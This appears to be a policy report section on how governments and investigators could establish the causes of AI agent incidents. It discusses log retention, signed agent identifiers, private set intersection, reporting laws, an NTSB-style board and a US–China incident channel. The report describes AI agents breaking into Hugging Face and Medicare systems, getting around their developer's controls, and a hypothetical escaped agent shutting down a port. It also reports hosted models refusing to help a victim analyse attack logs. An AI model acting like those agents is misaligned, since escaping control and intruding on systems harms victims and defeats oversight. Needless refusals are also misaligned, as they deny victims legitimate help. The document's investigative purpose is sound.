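These three cases are famous partly because people argued about the cause for so long, which means they can't show how often such disputes last or how governments usually behave in them. They suggest that a later answer about the cause often changes less than people expect, because by then governments have moved staff, changed rules and chosen allies, and would need a strong reason to reverse any of it.

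### The AI incidents of 2026

The main AI incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about how governments respond when the cause stays in doubt. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face eight days after it ended. The RubyGems packages remained unexplained for four months. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion and its culprit from the same email.

There is little record of what governments do before an incident is attributed. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and no government is known to have publicly accused anyone before OpenAI spoke. The same is true of RubyGems, although many of the packages contacted British government websites. This is weak evidence against the idea that governments rush to blame a rival, but the RubyGems agents were collecting public information and did little visible damage. A blackout or a death would have put ministers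 under much more pressure. If the Hugging Face incident had stayed unexplained for longer, that could also have helped supporters of the ban on open-source models that the Trump administration was considering.

The Medicare case shows that officials can be slow even when they know the culprit. Services Australia had OpenAI's admission by email and still waited more than a week to ask for details. If the email had been anonymous, an observer might have blamed the delay on uncertainty about who was responsible.

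The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 comes closest to a lasting dispute. The claim that China sponsored it still depends largely on evidence that only Anthropic has seen. As with Havana syndrome, officials discussed the threat without waiting for proof of who was behind it. A congressional committee held a hearing in December 2025, with a witness from the company.

An unresolved AI case would probably be harder to reopen than any of the three older ones. German investigators searched the Andromeda about four months after the explosions and still found traces of explosives. An AI company that normally deletes its customers' prompts after 30 days could have nothing left by then. A private company would also hold the evidence at first. In the Havana case, a new director of national intelligence could order a review of the files because her agencies held them. To review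 an AI developer's transcripts, a government would need a court order, a law or the developer's consent, and all three could fail with a company abroad.

Models also change much faster than the evidence in those earlier cases did. Scientists can still study early samples of the coronavirus, but the agent that caused an incident may be out of use a few months later, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the main model only a few weeks later. Rules written for that model might then apply to systems that no longer behave like it. An AI case could be easier in one respect, because a company can copy a model and its transcripts exactly, whereas nobody can go back and examine a diplomat on the day he fell ill. But someone has to decide to keep the copy before it's clear there will be a dispute.

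The worst case would involve two rival states. Suppose an agent from a Chinese developer shuts down an American port, and the developer says that it escaped from a test. American officials would want to run the model themselves, but China might refuse in order to protect its most advanced technology. Chinese experts could examine it instead, but American officials would have little reason to trust a finding that cleared the Chinese government. The joint study of COVID-19 had the same weakness, because it relied heavily on data that Chinese scientists had collected and analysed. China would be no more likely to trust experts from an American laboratory if the roles were reversed. The American government could still disconnect the port from outside networks, repair it and warn other operators that day, but it might never find an examiner both countries would trust.

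## What would make causes and culprits easier to establish?

Most AI incidents don't require two rival states to agree on an examiner, which they may never do. Australia needed an earlier email, and Hugging Face needed someone to compare its clues with OpenAI's records. Several proposed remedies would have helped in one of these cases, but none would have helped in every incident of 2026.

### Keeping the evidence

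Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the agent used, and to give investigators these records and access to the system on request. Public databases of AI incidents can't replace this, because contributions are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought.

Four recent cases give a rough idea of how long to keep records. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents a week after the attack ended, and found the Medicare intrusion after about eight weeks. Outsiders took four months to trace the RubyGems packages. Anthropic needed about seven months to find Claude's break-ins of January 2026. A developer that deleted its records after 30 days could have investigated only the Hugging Face attack. Even six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs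 of high-risk systems (a duty the EU has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest), would have been too short for the Claude break-ins. A year would cover all four cases. But some incidents may never be discovered because their records were deleted first, so the known cases probably understate the time needed.

Most of those records came from the developers' own tests and contain little private information about customers, so the case for keeping them for years is strong. Customers' conversations are more private. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the duty ended after about four months. A narrower rule would let the company delete conversations on schedule unless a victim or an authority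 gave it good reason to preserve those from particular accounts. This would protect most customers' privacy, but it couldn't recover conversations deleted before the victim noticed the attack.

Keeping old model versions is cheap by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The main drawback is the risk that someone steals or misuses a dangerous model. OpenAI addressed that risk by encrypting the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Encryption is a good way to preserve evidence as long as an investigator can eventually run the model.

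### Number plates for agents

An agent could also carry an identifier that links it to its operator. In one version, the developer signs each of the agent's requests to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the developer has published. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT's browsing agent in 2025. Like a car's number plate, the identifier needn't reveal to the website who the customer is. It can include a serial number that only the developer can link to an account, and the developer can keep that link private until a court asks for it.

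In the Matplotlib case, the operator remained anonymous even when they came forward. An identifier would have led investigators to the operator's account, though not to the instructions in it. On the German wiki, signed edits would have saved the researchers most of their detective work.

Identifiers help much less with break-ins. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from an outside machine they had taken over, and commands sent from there would have had no OpenAI signature. Commands from an open-weight model on an attacker's computer wouldn't have one either. Someone who stole a signing key could sign an attack in its owner's name. Investigators should therefore treat a valid signature as a good lead, but infer almost nothing from a missing one.

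### Comparing clues in private

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing lists of stolen credentials. A standing service could compare any victim's list with those of every large developer, but neither side will want to hand over its list. The victim's list may include passwords that still work, and the developer's records contain information about its customers' business.

Both could send hashes of their clues to a neutral party, which would look for matches. This is safe for long random passwords but not for internet addresses. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, so anyone who obtained the hashes could hash every possible address and see which ones matched.

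A technique called private set intersection avoids this. The victim turns each clue x into a number H(x) and raises it to a secret power a. The developer does the same to each item y in its records with its own secret power b. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power:

Victim's clue: H(x) → H(x)ᵃ → H(x)ᵃᵇ

Developer's item: H(y) → H(y)ᵇ → H(y)ᵇᵃ

The order of the powers makes no difference, so the final numbers are equal if x and y are the same. If they differ, neither side can work out what the other's item was. (The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret powers.)

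A match can still be accidental. Suppose a victim submits 50 clues, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing innocently in a given developer's records, perhaps because it is the address of a popular service. The chance of at least one accidental match with that developer is about 5%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one has an accidental match rises to about 39%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the clues as independent.) The service would have to weigh how rare each matching clue is, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did informally when they found they had the same stranger's storage account.

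If such a service had existed on 16 July, it might have saved four days, because OpenAI's transcripts already contained working Hugging Face credentials. It would rely on developers to extract the right items from their transcripts and not deliberately leave any out. It would not have helped Services Australia, which didn't know there had been an intrusion and so had no clues to submit. In a case like that, the developer has to search its own records for systems its agents shouldn't have accessed and tell the owners of those systems.

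### Models that will help the victim

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline among the measures that worked. It also lists behaviour that may reveal an AI attacker, such as many actions in parallel, repeated actions, and log entries the model made up. AI is good at finding such patterns in thousands of commands, but Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model because the leading hosted models refused the task.

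Developers could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, so that a hospital wouldn't have to prove it was the victim during an attack. Criminals would apply too, but they can already get help reading an attack log from an open-weight model, so refusing to help victims provides little protection.

A victim that uses another company's AI model to investigate might also be sending its evidence to a suspect. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have given OpenAI the evidence against OpenAI's own agents, along with the stolen credentials. It would be better for governments or security companies to keep a capable model on their own machines. Such a model would make an investigation faster, but it couldn't supply records that only the culprit's developer holds.

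### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act requires the same of developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines to the EU rules.

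| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk | Largely the same categories as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
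| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services (the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
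| Evidence | No general duty to keep transcripts or model versions | No general duty to keep transcripts or model versions | Under the code, five years for documentation of the incident |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the attack, the deadline for reporting it would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, so it could have met all three. But none of the deadlines would have started running while Hugging Face was looking for its intruder, because OpenAI didn't yet know that it had anything to report.

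The laws also don't define when a company counts as knowing something. OpenAI's responders had seen agents moving through its network on 27 June, but its leaders hadn't worked out what this meant. If an incident counts as discovered only once senior staff understand it, a company gains time by not asking its staff what they have seen. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, had a better test, under which the reporting period also began when a developer learned facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A law could also require companies to search recent records when a victim publishes clues that point to an AI agent. Both changes would produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the first report can be a few lines long.

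The thresholds are a bigger problem than the deadlines. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email almost four weeks after discovering the intrusion, later than any of the deadlines would allow. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the intrusion under any of the three sets of rules, because the agent had reached only aggregate statistics and nobody was hurt. California's definition of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that, so OpenAI would have had to report it there only if the agents' efforts to get around its controls counted as the last kind of incident in California's list. The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because it excludes research and testing on models before their release, and an unreleased model did most of the attacking.

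The reports also go to officials, and none of these rules generally requires the developer to tell the victim. However, SB 53 lets members of the public, including victims, report incidents to California's office. If the office received one report from a victim who didn't know what had happened and another from a developer in the same week, it might connect them.

Insurers could require some of the evidence that the laws don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers make a structured forensic report a condition of settling major claims, and line up technical investigators in advance. A hospital that might lose its payout has a strong reason to copy its server before restoring it. But insurers have a financial interest in what the investigation finds. After NotPetya, several refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that a Russian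 attack fell under the exclusion for acts of war. The New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and many cyber policies now have broader exclusions for state-backed attacks. An investigator who works for the insurer might therefore be too quick to blame a state.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or enforce its recommendations. Its rules describe an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding with no adverse parties. The manufacturer and the airline may send technical staff to help, but not lawyers. Nobody may use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can use the underlying facts.

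The separation isn't complete, since a finding that a pilot pulled the wrong lever will embarrass him whatever the board calls it. But it lets the board stop once it has established what happened. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, killing 217 people, Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation. The board found that the relief first officer had brought the plane down by the way he moved the controls, but it could not determine why he did so. Egypt rejected the finding and blamed a mechanical fault. Many AI incidents call for the same kind of finding, in which investigators are highly confident about what was done but can't say why.

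One part of the NTSB's law would work badly for AI. If the US attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over as lead investigator. When an AI agent causes harm, investigators may not learn whether anyone intended it until the end of the investigation. A board for AI incidents would have to start work before anyone knew whether there had been a crime, and keep its access to the evidence if the police got involved.

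A board would also need the access that METR has asked for, which according to The Decoder includes models, training data, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. It would need the power to compel a developer to provide this access and, within hours of an incident being reported, to order the developer to stop deleting records. It would also have to decide for itself what to publish. METR and Redwood had little of this access or authority at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact their report.

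### Voluntary or compulsory access?

Voluntary access has advantages. The first outside investigators were in OpenAI's offices eight days after the company admitted responsibility, whereas a new agency might have taken longer to hire people who could read the transcripts. METR also suggests starting with a narrow investigation to give the public basic facts quickly, which is easier with the developer's help. However, a developer with more to hide than OpenAI could refuse access.

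Developers can object that compulsory access would expose their trade secrets. The NTSB handles aircraft manufacturers' secrets, but models are riskier to share than engine drawings because a thief could run a stolen model without having to build anything. Investigators don't usually need a copy of the model, though, because they can query it on the developer's premises and take away only the answers. To find out which agents attacked Hugging Face, they needed transcripts and the message board, which reveal little about how OpenAI builds its models. To find out why the agents attacked, they might need training data and methods, which are much more sensitive. A law could give investigators automatic access to records such as transcripts, and access to training data and methods only for the most serious incidents.

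A harder objection to answer is that compulsory investigations, like liability, would discourage disclosure. Unlike an airline after a crash, a developer can often hide what happened if the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion. Keeping the board's conclusions out of lawsuits would reduce the legal risk of disclosure, but it wouldn't do much to limit the damage to a company's reputation.

Aviation's second reporting system may be a better model for smaller incidents. Pilots and others can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation was a crime or involved an accident. Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database for AI, run by the American standards agency NIST, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. OpenAI could have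 sent the alert of 27 June to such a database. These reports would help other developers recognise the same behaviour in their agents, but a victim couldn't use them to find out who attacked it, because the database would have removed the name.

### The US–China incident channel

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "SI", for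 "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

Neither statement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would have fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

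Triolo also points out that each government must first learn of incidents from its own companies, so each would need a domestic reporting requirement. The United States has no general federal requirement. California may pass the reports it receives to Washington but doesn't have to, so the American official on the line might first learn from China that an agent had escaped.

There was little sign of progress on these details in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*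 reports that this understanding appears in no written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of the technology but no specific limits on military systems. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round.

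Even a well-run channel can't verify a state's claim that its agent escaped, but the time of the message is evidence. Suppose a state would warn the other side before the victim noticed anything in 40% of real accidents, but in only 5% of deliberate attacks, since a warning would spoil the attack. An early warning then favours an accident by 8 to 1, whereas the same claim after an accusation is worth almost nothing. (The percentages are invented, and a state that knew this reasoning might sometimes send a false early warning as cover.)

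The sender can also offer a test. Suppose the Chinese government says that a developer will shut its agents down at 14:00, and the attack on an American port stops then. The Americans regain use of the port and learn that the developer controls the agents, but not whether anyone ordered the attack.

All of this requires the other government to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Regular messages about minor incidents would help build that habit and show each side what a truthful report from the other looks like. This favours Triolo's low threshold over Chan's high one.

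### An international attribution body

Researchers at RAND proposed in 2017 that independent experts from companies and universities should investigate major cyberattacks together, without government members. Nobody has built such a body with real authority. The closest working example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members voted in 2018 to let it identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. In 2020, despite Syria's refusal to cooperate, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, and Russia had already used its veto in 2017 to end an earlier investigation run jointly with the United Nations.

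An AI body could also learn a good deal from evidence on the victim's side. To learn the rest, it would need the developer's country to cooperate, though that country might not have to hand over its secrets.

| What the accused side claims | A possible check | What stays secret | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered these transcripts since the incident | The developer sent their hashes to the body when it recorded them | The text, until an investigation needs it | Whether the transcripts were complete and true to begin with |
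| The model does this without orders | Inspectors rerun the incident at the developer's offices, on a model whose hash the body already holds | The model's weights | Whether someone gave an order this time |
| The victim's clues don't match our records | Private set intersection | Every clue that doesn't match | Whether the developer left something out |

These checks require preparation, because a developer can't prove after an attack what its records looked like before it. Governments would therefore have to persuade developers to deposit hashes routinely, including hashes of military models, and militaries would probably refuse.

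Private matching could also protect an accuser's intelligence sources, since the accuser could submit a server name without explaining how it got the name. However, the best evidence of a state's involvement may be an intercepted order, and there is no comparable way to check an intercept without revealing that someone was listening. The accusing government could show the intercept to a few of the body's experts in confidence, but the accused state would have to trust experts who had seen evidence it wasn't allowed to answer. Such a body could often establish whose agent it was and how that agent behaves, but could rarely prove to both sides that a government gave the order.
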